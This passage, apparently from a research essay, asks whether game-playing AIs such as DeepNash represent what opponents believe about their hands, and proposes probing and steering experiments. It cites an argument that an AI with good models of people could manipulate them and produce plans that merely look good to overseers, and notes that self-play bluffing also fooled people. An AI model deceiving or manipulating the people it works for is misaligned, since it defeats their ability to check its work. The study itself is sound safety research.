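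Designers built this third kind of content into some game programs. DeepStack's range for its own hand represents what an observer could infer about its cards. DeepNash's input includes the probabilities that an opponent could assign to each of its pieces, and the rule about passed-up attacks was in effect a small intervention on those probabilities. With the rule on, DeepNash gave up some hopeless bluffs, as a policy should if it uses the opponent's beliefs. However, this evidence is an informal observation, and the beliefs came from the input rather than from the network's own inference.

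Researchers could test whether a network has learned by itself to represent what the opponent believes about the agent's cards. They would compare pairs of games in which the agent has the same cards and the same evidence about the opponent's cards, but has revealed different things about its own. A probe would have to recover the belief the opponent should hold in each game. Researchers would then steer the network from one belief to the other and check whether it bluffs as it would in the other game.

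Whether such representations develop matters for AI safety. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that an advanced AI with a good model of people could manipulate them more easily, and that its work would be harder for them to check because it could produce plans that merely look good to them. They suggest that a system trained in an automatically generated virtual world is less likely to develop such a model than one trained on human text and video, but note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. DeepNash and Ataraxos are useful test cases because they learned from self-play alone. Any model of an opponent inside them would be a model of a player like themselves, yet DeepNash's bluffs also worked on people. Restricting a system to a narrow domain may therefore keep it from learning much about people specifically,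 but not from learning to deceive them within that domain.
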